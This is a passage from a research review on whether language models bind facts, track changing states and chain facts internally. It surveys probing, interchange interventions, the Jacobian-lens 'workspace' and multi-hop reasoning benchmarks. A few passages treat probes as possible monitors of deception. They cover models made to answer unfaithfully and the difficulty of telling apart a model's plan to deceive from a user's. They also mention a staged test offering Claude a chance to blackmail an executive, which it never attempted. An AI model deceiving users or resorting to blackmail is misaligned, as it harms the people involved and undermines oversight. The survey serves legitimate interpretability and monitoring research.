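An interchange intervention on two prompts with the same last sentence could distinguish the two views. Both prompts begin with an apple in Box A, a key in Box B and a coin in Box C. The base prompt continues with "Swap A and B. Swap B and C." and the source prompt with "Swap A and C. Swap B and C." The experimenter replaces the activations of the whole last sentence in the base prompt, at every layer, with those from the source prompt, then asks what each box contains.

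| Question | Late gathering | Complete maintained state | Update of only the boxes named in the last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | key | coin | key |
| Box B | coin | apple | apple |
| Box C | apple | key | key |

If the last sentence holds only the instruction to swap B and C, the replacement does not change the answers, because the instruction is the same in both prompts. If it holds the resulting arrangement, the answers should follow the source prompt, even if the model stores the arrangement as tags and fetches the words later, because both prompts begin with the same list. The test needs a model that reliably answers such questions without written reasoning, which rules out the settings in which CodeLlama usually failed.

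## Can the bound facts be read from the activations?

Suppose a model has read "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." but has not yet been asked a question. If it has stored two bound facts, a program with access only to the activations should be able to list them. If the model instead assembles facts only when they are needed to answer a question, the activations may contain the information required to list the facts but not the assembled facts, and the program would have to assemble them itself. So when a decoder recovers facts from the activations, we still need to determine how much of the assembly it did.

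A probe that finds the right words in the activations has not necessarily recovered the fact they express. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ordinary probes deliver concepts, such as "cat", rather than propositions, such as "the cat sat on the mat".

### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, gave early evidence that a probe can recover facts about entities from a model's activations. They studied BART and T5, transformers in which one part, the encoder, reads a text and another part writes the continuation. They trained both further on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and on transcripts of a text adventure game. They then used a linear probe to predict which statements, such as "the chest is open", were true at the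 end of each text.

| Source of the prediction | One beaker right (%) | All beakers right (%) | One game entity or pair right (%) | Whole game state right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most frequent state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

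The beaker results are weak. The probe beat an untrained network by only about ten percentage points per beaker. Kim and Schuster re-examined this study and found that the probe almost always failed when a beaker's contents had changed in any way other than being emptied. The game results are stronger. T5 got 38.9 percent of whole game states right without further training on the game, so most of the ability came from training on ordinary text.

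Li and colleagues could read a beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that describe its *initial* contents, because the encoder lets every token attend to later ones. In a left-to-right model, the activations at those early words can't contain information about later changes, so a probe would have to read the final contents from later tokens.

The records of different entities were separate for the beakers but mixed in the game. Reading a beaker's state from the description of a different beaker was barely more accurate than guessing the most frequent state. In the game, reading one entity's state from the mentions of another, for example a chest's state from the mentions of a key, lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

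The most convincing experiment edits the model's encoding of a text. Two texts begin with the same beakers, but one ends by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. Li and colleagues encoded both, then replaced the encoded description of the second beaker in the first text with the one from the second text. No real text had produced this mixture, but it should represent both beakers as empty, so the model should not go on to pour from either. T5's next instruction was consistent with both beakers being empty in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two unedited texts. The edit left the fact about the first beaker mostly intact, with instructions consistent with it being empty 86.8 percent of the time, down from 93.0. This is reasonable evidence that one fact can be changed in isolation, though only for beakers that had just been drained,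 which is about the simplest change possible.

### Building facts out of words

Checking whole statements one at a time becomes impractical as the number of possible statements grows. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead detect the words separately and then work out which belong together. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, and texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Their method has three steps:

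1. Four word-level probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods, check every token. Each word has a direction, computed from the average activation where it appears. The probe picks the word whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or nothing if all the products fall below a threshold.
2. For each country, occupation or food found, a "binding similarity" score compares its activation with that of each name found.
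3. The attribute goes to the name with the highest score.

The method decodes which words belong together but not how they are related. It doesn't need to decode the relation, because a country always means "lives in" and a food always means "likes to eat". It would therefore not distinguish the country where Bob was born from the country where he lives.

The binding similarity score needs the tags that Feng and Steinhardt had proposed. Their earlier experiments measured how one person's tag differs from another's and how one country's tag differs from another's, but not how a person's tag relates to the tag of the matching country. Feng and colleagues assume that some matrix *H* connects them, so that

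*b*_E(*k*)ᵀ *H* *b*_A(*k*′)

is large only when *k* = *k*′, where *b*_E and *b*_A are the tags on entities and attributes. To find *H*, they start with a two-fact prompt and move the tags to their midpoints, so the model can no longer tell who lives where and gives each country a probability of about one half. Then they push the two people's activations apart along a direction *x* and the two countries' activations apart along a direction *y*, and measure *F*(*x*, *y*), the average probability of the right answer. If the answer depends on how well the two pushes match, then roughly

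*F*(*x*, *y*) = ½ + *x*ᵀ*Hy*,

and *H* is the second derivative of *F*, taken once with respect to *x* and once with respect to *y*. (Such matrices of second derivatives are called Hessians.) Pushing only the people or only the countries restores nothing, so *H* picks out pairs of directions that work together.

Only a few directions in *H* matter much. Feng and colleagues kept the strongest 50 of 5,120, which they call the binding subspace, and defined the similarity of activations *Z*ₛ and *Z*ₜ as

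*d*(*s*, *t*) = *Z*ₛᵀ *U S*² *U*ᵀ *Z*ₜ,

where *U* holds the 50 directions and *S* their strengths. The score treats names and attributes alike, so it can work only if the tag on "Bob" resembles the tag on "Thailand". Feng and Steinhardt had left open whether it does.

To check that the model uses this subspace, Feng and colleagues gave it prompts about three people and swapped only these 50 dimensions of the activations between two of them. This swapped the model's answers about those two people, and it worked for every pair, even though *H* was calculated from prompts about two people. A subspace trained directly to produce such swaps in two-person prompts failed between the second and third person, so the subspace from the Hessian seems to reflect something more general than the pattern in the two-person prompts.

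The similarity score worked less well with three people, because it did not clearly separate the second from the third. The subspace also partly reflects the relative order of the words, which fits the view that the tags are at least partly ordinal numbers.

### Templates, stories and Spanish

Feng and colleagues fitted the probes only on simple templates such as "Carol lives in Italy." GPT-3.5 rewrote the same facts as short stories, then translated the stories into Spanish. The table compares the decoded facts with the answers the model gives when asked directly. Overlap is the number of facts in both the decoded list and the true list, divided by the number in either.

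| | Templates | Short stories | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts right, decoded (%) | 97 | 55 | 26 |
| All six facts right, model asked (%) | 100 | 93 | 40 |
| Overlap, decoded | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Overlap, model asked | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Overlap, decoded with a random subspace | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The last row gives the score for finding the concepts without binding them correctly. A decoder that found every word but assigned all six attributes to one person would get three facts right and three wrong. Its list and the true list would share three of nine distinct facts, an overlap of 0.33. The scores with the binding subspace are far above that, even in Spanish.

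Most of the errors in the harder texts come from the probes finding the wrong words rather than from the binding. In the stories, the probes for names, foods, countries and occupations found exactly the right words in 99, 85, 92 and 88 percent of texts. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68 percent of stories, not far above the 55 percent in which the decoder got every fact. For the Spanish texts, the same calculation gives 35 percent, and the decoder got every fact in 26 percent. The main problem in Spanish is the food probe, which found exactly the right words in 58 percent of texts.

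### When the model's answers are wrong

Feng and colleagues also made the model's answers unreliable in three ways: they put a misleading instruction in the prompt, trained the model further to answer wrongly about certain texts, and asked questions that invite gender stereotypes. The misleading instruction cut the overlap between the model's answers and the truth to about 0.5, while the overlap for the decoded facts stayed within 0.02 of its earlier values. After the further training, the model's answers had no overlap with the truth, but the decoded facts still scored 0.68, down from 0.78. Stereotypes affected the decoded facts too, but less than they affected the answers.

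Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully, and that such probes might serve as monitors. But the first two cases are favourable to probes. A model that follows an instruction to give false answers needs the true ones to avoid them. The stereotypes are more worrying because they seem to have distorted the binding as well as the answers. If a model stores the facts wrongly, a probe will reproduce the error, so it can only reveal answers that differ from what the model stored.

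### One activation or a whole story

All of these facts stayed fixed throughout the text. Liu tested changing facts with bAbI, a collection of simple artificial stories in which people walk between rooms and pick up or put down objects. If Mary picks up the football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the football is in the garden too, although the last sentence doesn't mention the football. After every sentence, the decoders had to give the location of every object from Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the full stop in a middle layer.

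A linear probe trained directly on object locations got 42.0 percent of them right and never got a whole story right. The more successful decoders first predict where each person is and who is holding each object, and then apply a fixed rule:

- If someone is holding the object, it is wherever that person is.
- If nobody is holding it, it is where it was after the previous sentence.

The table shows how much depended on letting the decoder connect one sentence with the next.

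| How the decoder predicts people and holders | Object locations right (%) | Whole stories right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From each sentence's activation alone | 46.2 | 0.1 |
| Also assumes that things tend to stay the same | 67.4 | 3.5 |
| Also learns which sentences bring a change | 98.1 | 82.8 |

The best decoder in the table can use later sentences to interpret earlier ones, since it chooses the most likely sequence for the whole story. A version limited to the sentences so far still reached 97.3 percent. The full version reached between 97.2 and 98.7 percent on activations from four other models.

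These scores do not prove that the models keep an accurate record of the story. In Liu's control experiment, the decoder reached 98.5 percent when it received only the input embeddings of the current sentence, which are the vectors that represent its words before any layer has processed them. Those vectors contain nothing about earlier sentences, so the decoder must have kept the record itself.

From a single activation, Liu's decoder got people's locations right 50.9 percent of the time and objects' holders 74.6 percent of the time. Both scores should have been much higher if the model kept an up-to-date record at each full stop. This agrees with what Tang and colleagues found for objects in boxes, and it is consistent with the view that the model records each sentence's own event and combines these records in later layers. But Liu's main tests covered one layer and one token per sentence,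 and the model could keep an up-to-date record elsewhere or in a form that these decoders miss.

### The verbalizable workspace

A monitor would be more convenient if it could read a model's activations as words, with no need to train a separate probe for every topic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool for this, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the residual stream *h*_ℓ at position *t* affects the final layer at that position and all later ones, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand texts:

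*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ, and then by the matrix the model uses to score its next word, gives a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary thus has its own direction in the residual stream. The J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

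In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of a concept's representation typically made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but it influenced the model's answers more than the rest did. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then replaced part of that item's representation with the corresponding part of another item's. Replacing the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they replaced everything else. They call the J-space a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a small selection of its contents to many specialised processes.

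The lens outputs a list of separate words. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "spider", "legs" and "eight", which doesn't show how the model relates the words. They leave open whether the workspace has more structure than such a list. The missing relations matter for monitoring. In an example from Dawlah and colleagues, a plan by the model to deceive the user and a plan by the user to deceive the model reduce to the same four words. The first might call for stopping the model, while the second might mean that the model has noticed an attack.

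Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, contains a similarly ambiguous example. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive, and the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail". The model never attempted blackmail in the unmodified test. The words alone can't show whether it was considering blackmail or had only recognised the opportunity.

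### Testing the workspace for roles

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the workspace contains roles in three models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, the last of which is trained to follow instructions. They wrote 600 sets of four sentences, using pairs such as doctor and nurse in several grammatical constructions. Each set varies whether a person is the agent (the one who acts) or the patient (the one acted on), and who comes first. The model then completes "Who treated someone? Answer: The". Here is one set, with the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer":

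| Sentence | Doctor's role | Probability of "doctor" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | 0.994 | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | 0.995 | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | 0.267 | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | 0.085 | −2.38 |

The sign follows the role whatever the word order, so the model clearly understands the sentences. (It is less sure of itself when the lawyer does the treating, presumably because doctors usually do.)

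A linear probe was then used to distinguish agent from patient, a task where chance accuracy is 50 percent. Its input was the whole activation at the end of the sentence, the activation's J-space part (built from 16 word directions), everything outside the J-space, or the activation's projection onto 16 random directions. The random directions are a needed control because any 16 dimensions contain less information than the whole residual stream.

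| Role decoded from | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) | Gemma-3-27B-IT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Everything outside the J-space | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| 16 random directions | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| J-space | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

Nearly all the information about roles therefore lies outside the part of the activations that the lens can put into words. More flexible probes didn't change this. The J-space does only slightly worse than random directions in the Gemma models. The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because the 16 word directions vary from sentence to sentence while the random ones stay fixed. But a monitor would need the J-space to do far better than random directions.

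The near-perfect scores in the first row hold only for pairs of people that the probe had seen in training. When Dawlah and colleagues held out a pair, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28 percent, well below chance. They attribute this to the probing setup, since accuracy fell below chance for every source of activations. At the token for the person, probes on the whole residual stream scored 59 to 64 percent on new pairs, and probes on the J-space scored 51 to 52 percent. So there is some sign of a general code for "agent", but a probe trained on doctors and nurses would not reliably identify who is deceiving whom.

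### Steering and removing the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues' result that pushing activations along a role direction changes a model's reports but not its binding depends on how they measured binding. A push towards "agent" might only make the model more inclined to say "doctor". It would then raise the log-odds equally in all four sentences above and leave the gap between the agent sentences (8.56 on average) and the patient sentences (−1.69) at 10.25. A push that changes the role itself should have more effect where the doctor is the patient, which would narrow the gap. A push towards "patient" should narrow it from the other side. Their binding score is the average narrowing,

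BS = −½ (Δ*G*_agent + Δ*G*_patient),

where Δ*G* is the change in the gap after each push.

In Gemma-3-12B, the two pushes moved the log-odds by +0.94 and −0.99, while a random push moved them by −0.01. The binding scores did not differ from the controls in this way. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, for example, the strongest push scored −0.18, and a push along the direction for a person not in the sentence scored −0.22.

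This is weak evidence that the workspace plays no part in binding. A push that moves the log-odds by about 1 is small compared with a gap of 10. A check on the editing method also failed. Swapping the word directions for "doctor" and "nurse" should have made the model more likely to name the other person, but it changed the probability by less than half a percentage point in every model. Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may have been too weak.

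In their last experiment, they removed the ten most active word directions and compared the damage on two tasks, naming the agent and recalling which person matched a professional description. They subtracted the share of performance lost on recall from the share lost on naming the agent, so that a general loss of ability would not count as a loss of binding. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the directions at the person's token cut accuracy at naming the agent from 99 to 74 percent, while removing them at the end of the sentence had no effect. The loss specific to binding at the person's token was 0.275, compared with 0.006 for random directions, and two other versions of the lens gave similar results.

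Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no damage. The result for Gemma-3-12B is less clear. Its accuracy on roles fell from 88 to 74 percent, but its recall also fell, the two tasks were not equally difficult for it to begin with, and removing random directions also did some damage. Dawlah and colleagues therefore don't count it, which leaves only one of the three models showing the effect. They can't tell whether that model differs because of its size or its instruction training. Qwen3.6-27B is about the same size as that model but has no instruction training, which slightly favours training as the explanation, although the two models come from different families.

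Most models, then, may look up who did what without using the workspace. Anthropic's findings for Claude are compatible with this. Claude could still extract facts from passages about as well as before when the most active contents of its J-space were removed throughout a text, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough for safety, partly because well-practised behaviour can bypass it. Dawlah and colleagues tested sentences about doctors and students, not a model making plans, so we don't know how well a workspace monitor could tell who is deceiving whom in practice.

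### From readable to used

A decoder can succeed because the model has bound two words or because the text makes the answer easy to guess. In Feng and colleagues' templates, a decoder could always get the right answer by attaching each attribute to the nearest earlier name. Two findings are stronger evidence for stored binding. The same 50 directions also group the words correctly in sentences of the form "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", where Laura is the nearest earlier name to both countries. Exchanging these directions also changes the model's answers.

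A model may keep a copy of a bound fact that it doesn't use, such as the record of the previous entity in *Slot Machines*. To test that record, the experimenters gave the model a list of people and their traits and had it name the person with a given trait. They copied in activations from a prompt in which two people had swapped traits, replacing either the record made while the model read about each person or the copy still present while it read about the next one. If the model used both, either replacement could change its answer. A probe could read the trait from either, but according to Gurnee and colleagues' summary of the paper, the model can use only the first record when it gets an explicit question.

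Whether a model uses a piece of information can also depend on the task. Anthropic gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Testing only one of these tasks could have misled an experimenter about the others.

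A part of the activations can also matter for binding even if a probe fails to read roles from it. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, a probe could hardly read roles from the J-space at the person's token, yet removing the J-space's main directions there made the model worse at identifying roles. Those directions may carry something that later layers need to assign a role, such as who the person is, without carrying the role itself.

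The binding subspace is the strongest candidate for a representation that can be read and that the model uses, since researchers can decode facts from it and change the model's answers by editing it. The evidence comes from one 13-billion-parameter model and prompts about two or three people whose facts never change. No decoder has yet recovered a complete, current record of changing facts from a left-to-right language model trained on ordinary text without doing much of the tracking itself.

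## Can a model chain two facts from the prompt without writing out the steps?

Chaining is a stricter test than retrieval. The earlier prompt was "Alice's brother is Bob. Carol's brother is Dan. Bob lives in Thailand. Dan lives in Peru." To answer "Where does Alice's brother live?" without writing out the steps, the model must find the bridge entity, Bob, early enough and in a form it can use as the query for a second lookup.

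A three-layer transformer could chain the two facts in two ways. In the table, each name is a single token, and it leaves out the difference between "brother" and "lives in".

| Layer | Following the question | Merging facts while reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Bob" receives a copy of "Alice", and "Thailand" a copy of "Bob" | The same |
| 2 | The question, which contains "Alice", matches the copy of "Alice" at "Bob" and fetches "Bob" | "Thailand", which now has a copy of "Bob", matches the earlier "Bob" and fetches "Alice" from it |
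| 3 | The question, now with "Bob", matches the copy of "Bob" at "Thailand" and fetches "Thailand" | The question matches the copy of "Alice" at "Thailand" and fetches "Thailand" |

In the left-hand column, the network doesn't combine the two facts until the question arrives. In the right-hand column, it has already linked Thailand with Alice by then, so answering the question takes a single lookup. This is a version of the dispute over whether models assemble facts on demand or build up a record as they read, and small networks can help settle it.

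### From guessing to following a chain

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on a minimal version of this task. Each input contained five chains of the form A → B, B → C. The ten pairs came in random order, except that a chain's first pair always preceded its second. The tokens came from a vocabulary of 30 and changed roles with every input, so the network could not rely on memorised pairs. The last token repeated the first token of one chain, and the network had to output the token at the end of that chain.

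For roughly the first 400 training steps, the network learned only to pick one of the five ends at random, which required telling ends from bridges. In the second layer, the second token of each pair attended equally to the first tokens of all the pairs so far. In the third layer, the last token added up the contents of all the second tokens. A bridge such as Bob occurs once as the second token of a pair, which raised its score, and once as the first token of a later pair, which lowered it. The two effects cancelled, so only the ends kept a positive score.

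After about 800 steps, accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. The network had switched to the method in the left-hand column, fetching the bridge in the second layer and the end in the third. Skipping the components that work on one position at a time made almost no difference to accuracy, so the network relied almost entirely on attention.

To explain why the change was so sudden, Guo and colleagues reduced the method to three numbers, one for each layer. Let *S*(*u*) = *e*ᵘ / (*e*ᵘ + *M*) be the attention that a token with score *u* receives when it competes with *M* tokens that score zero. The strengths of the three steps are then

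*w*₁ = *S*(α), *w*₂ = *S*(β*w*₁), *w*₃ = *S*(γ*w*₁*w*₂),

where training adjusts α, β and γ, and *w*₃ determines how strongly the network outputs the right end. While *w*₁ and *w*₂ are small, increasing γ achieves almost nothing, because γ acts only through their product. Each step becomes worth learning once the earlier ones work. When Guo and colleagues trained just these three numbers, the loss stayed flat for about a thousand steps and then collapsed. The small model has no way to guess among ends, so the jump must come from the lookups falling into place.

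The network never used the merging method, even though both methods need exactly three layers for two hops. This supports assembly on demand, at least for this task.

Larger pretrained models resembled the half-trained network. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B two-hop questions from six templates, on subjects such as grandparents and the families that species belong to. The model did well with one chain in the prompt. Adding a second, irrelevant chain halved the probability of the right answer, as would happen if the model were guessing between the ends of the two chains. With more chains, the right answer was hardly more probable than the end of any other chain. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B behaved similarly with one irrelevant chain. With several, the Llama-3.1 and Qwen models gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, and Guo and colleagues suggest that these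 two models are close to the jump.

They then trained Llama-2-7B further on 1,000 prompts, each with one irrelevant chain. The model became reliable on prompts with up to four irrelevant chains, although this training had never included more than one. They interpret this as the same transition in a larger model. The result is good evidence that the model learned something general about chains. However, they did not trace attention inside it, so the claim that it now works like the three-layer network is based only on its answers.

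### Following variable assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied longer chains. Their network had 12 layers and 38 million parameters, and its inputs were programs with 16 assignments. A program might include the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and end with a query for the value of z. Chains were one to four hops long. Some of the irrelevant lines formed their own chains, and others branched off the queried chain.

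| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | The answer is often the digit in the first line, or else the second |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99% | How to follow the assignments |

The shortcut from the middle phase works as well as it does because long chains usually start near the top of a program. The trained network still used it when the right answer was in the first line, moving that digit to the last token almost immediately. It used the slower method only where the shortcut would fail.

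Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to find the slower method, copying activations one position at a time from a run in which the chain started with a different digit. Between the sixth and ninth layers, the digit appeared at "8", then at the "b" in "q = b", then at the "q" in "z = q", each time in a deeper layer. By the tenth layer, it was at the variable in the question. One attention head took part in both the second and third hops, which suggests the network stores the result of each hop in much the same format.

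Wu and colleagues also examined how the network stores each assignment. At the right-hand side of an assignment, 10 dimensions of the activation predicted the digit there, and 26 others predicted the name of the variable on the left. Swapping only the digit dimensions between two programs changed the answer as expected in 92 percent of cases, and swapping only the name dimensions did so in 87 percent. Each position therefore works like a cell in a computer's memory, with a name to find it by and a separate value to return, which is what they mean by calling the residual stream addressable memory. The network is also a clear example of recombination and chaining occurring together.

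Their account of what the network tracks is less convincing. They trained linear probes to read every variable's value from the vector at the end of each line, and the best probe got 31 percent of assigned values right and only 9 percent of whole program states. From this they infer that the network tracks only the variables it needs. But the network was already passing the digit along the chain at tokens before the question, where a left-to-right network has no information about which variable the question will name, so it must be resolving other chains too. A network that stores each variable's value at that variable's own line would fail a probe that looks for all the values in one vector, but still have a record of most of the program.

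On this reading, one small network chains facts after the question and the other largely before it. The order of the facts may be the reason, though neither study varied it. In the programs, the value comes first, so each new assignment can use a value that is already available. In Guo and colleagues' task, the first hop always comes first, so when the network reads "Alice's brother is Bob", it has not yet read where Bob lives.

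The causal evidence is also weaker for longer chains. In four-hop programs, copying one position at a time traced the digit only through the second link. The network still answered accurately on chains of up to 13 hops, as long as the digit wasn't in the first two lines. Its 12 layers can't make 13 lookups at one per layer. It may combine several hops in one layer, or the test may get easier as chains grow, because a 13-hop chain in a program with 16 assignments leaves only three irrelevant lines.

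### How many layers a chain needs

Following the chain of facts from the question takes one layer per hop, plus an initial layer to link each token with its neighbour. Merging facts can take far fewer layers, because merged facts can themselves be merged. After the first layer, each token has a copy of the entity one step back in its chain. It can then fetch the entity two steps back in the second layer and four steps back in the third, with the distance doubling at each layer. Guo and colleagues credit Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky with a 2024 proof that a number of layers proportional to log *k* is both necessary and sufficient for *k* hops.

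With one layer for the initial copying and one for the final lookup, the numbers work out as follows.

| Hops | Layers, one hop at a time (*k* + 1) | Layers, doubling (log₂ *k* + 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

The small transformers that Li and colleagues trained on rearrangements of objects learned a doubling method of this kind without being taught it. Guo and colleagues' network didn't, but its task had only two hops, where doubling offers no advantage.

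The result shows what some setting of the weights could do, but training may never find that setting. A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, so the result does rule out a shortage of total layers as the reason such a model fails a two-hop question. The model could still have too few layers left for the two hops if it needs many to recognise names and many more to prepare its output.

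### Near chance in one test, near perfect in another

Measurements on pretrained models seem at first to contradict each other. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports a test that uses about the simplest possible two-hop question. The seven-sentence prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

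Allen-Zhu trained models from scratch on a trillion tokens of web text and tested them without further training. When the prompt stated the year directly, the models answered correctly at least 99 percent of the time. On the two-hop question, Transformers with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters stayed within five points of chance, and those with 8 billion reached about 50 percent. If a model guesses whenever it can't solve the question, 50 percent accuracy means that it solved one question in four. The 8-billion-parameter models lost most of their advantage over chance when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements. Changing the wording or the attribute made no difference.

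Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result from much larger models in *ImplicitHop*. They built chains of one to six real facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of a film's director, and replaced every name with an invented one so that the model couldn't answer from memory. Each prompt also contained 16 decoy chains with the same relations. With reasoning switched off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 100 percent of two-hop questions correctly and at least 94 percent of three-hop questions. On longer chains, Kimi, the best of the three, got 81 percent at four hops, 58 at five and 29 at six, while DeepSeek fell to chance by five hops and Nemotron by six.

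The same models did badly when the facts were edges in a random graph. The prompt listed the connections among 50 to 60 nodes with two-letter labels, and the models had to name a node exactly a given number of steps from a starting node. They were correct 99 to 100 percent of the time for a direct neighbour, 9 to 40 percent for a node two steps away, and 12 to 24 percent for a node three steps away.

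Even those figures overstate the models' ability, because a random guess would sometimes be right. Each node had three neighbours on average, and in graphs of that size and density, a randomly chosen node is two steps from a typical starting point about 14 percent of the time and three steps away about 25 percent of the time. At three steps, the models did no better than if they had picked a label at random. Results were similar on the other versions of the task. When asked whether a particular node was exactly three steps away, the models were right 49 to 56 percent of the time, and they could almost never count or list the nodes two or more steps away.

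Another positive result comes from a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which the prompt contained a lookup table for each hop, such as a list of physics Nobel Prize winners by year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables several times, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and over 75 percent of the four-hop questions, without written reasoning. The facts in the tables were real, so the model's memory may have helped, although it does much worse from memory alone.

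| Facts in the prompt | Models | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years, three chains | Base Transformers, 1.3 and 3 billion parameters | 28 to 38 | | 33 |
| Birth years, three chains | Base Transformers, 8 billion parameters | about 50 | | 33 |
| Invented names, 17 chains | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron | 100 | 94 or more | about 6 |
| Random graph | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron | 9 to 40 | 12 to 24 | about 14 and 25 |
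| Lookup tables, repeated | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 100 | under 5 |

### What might explain the difference

The number of irrelevant facts can't explain the differences in the table. Most of Allen-Zhu's models failed with just two irrelevant chains, while 16 barely affected DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. Irrelevant facts can still matter, since they reduced Llama-2-7B to guessing and models can keep only so many facts apart. But how the prompt arranges the facts might matter more than their number. Detkov and colleagues say only that the irrelevant facts are "mixed in". If the facts of one chain tended to stay close together, a model could find the last one partly by its position.

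Scale is a more promising explanation for the gap between the birth years and the invented names. Among Allen-Zhu's models, only the largest beat chance, and Allen-Zhu expects larger ones to do better. But scale does not help much with graphs. Detkov and colleagues ran the graph test on 15 models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and all of them followed the same pattern. They report chain results for only the three large models. Nobody has given the same set of chains to models of many sizes, so the effect of scale on chaining remains untested.

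Training after the main phase might matter as much as size. Allen-Zhu tested models that had only learned to continue web text, whereas companies train models such as Kimi and Claude further on instructions and worked problems. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had such training, could answer some two-hop questions when the prompt contained both facts and ten distractor chains in random order, so 8 billion parameters can be enough.

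Allen-Zhu doubts that a small amount of late training can add a skill like this, and recommends putting examples of reasoning into the training text from early on. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, however, 1,000 prompts were enough for Llama-2-7B. They may both be right, because the training prompts used the same six templates as the test, and the model could have learned the templates without gaining a skill that works on ordinary text. None of these studies includes a direct test, which would compare the same model before and after instruction training on the same chains.

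The contrast between chains and graphs needs a separate explanation, because the models are the same. Branching seems the most likely explanation, though it is also untested. In a chain, each lookup has one result. In the random graph, a node has three neighbours on average, so the first lookup is likely to return a mixture of three labels, which the second lookup then has to use as its query. The model also has to exclude the starting node and its direct neighbours, which no chain question requires.

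Other differences between the two tests could contribute. An edge such as "AB-CD" can be followed in either direction, but in a left-to-right model the position of "AB" can't contain any information about the "CD" that follows it. A graph of this size has about 80 edges, while a prompt with 17 two-hop chains has 34 facts. Meaningless labels don't help the model tell one kind of hop from another, whereas a chain question names the relation for each hop. Detkov and colleagues varied none of these separately.

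Repetition may help in the Claude test because the second copy of the facts comes after the question. The model can't use the question to pick out the relevant row of a table the first time it processes the facts, but the second time it could mark the bridge at the bridge's own row, before the end of the prompt. This is also speculation, but it fits the fact that repeating a prompt adds tokens without adding layers.

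### Facts from the prompt and facts from memory

Chaining is much harder when the facts come from the model's weights. Detkov and colleagues asked the same kinds of Wikidata questions using the real names, with no facts in the prompt, and kept only the chains in which the model knew every fact.

| Hops | From the prompt, invented names (%) | From memory (%) | From both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 37 to 64 | |
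| 4 | up to 81 | 12 or less | |
| 6 | 4 to 29 | 2 to 6 | 36 to 71 |

The last column comes from prompts that stated the facts using the real names. At six hops, its value is far higher than the sum of the other two. The model may recall a hop from memory when it fails to look it up in the prompt, or familiar names may be easier to match.

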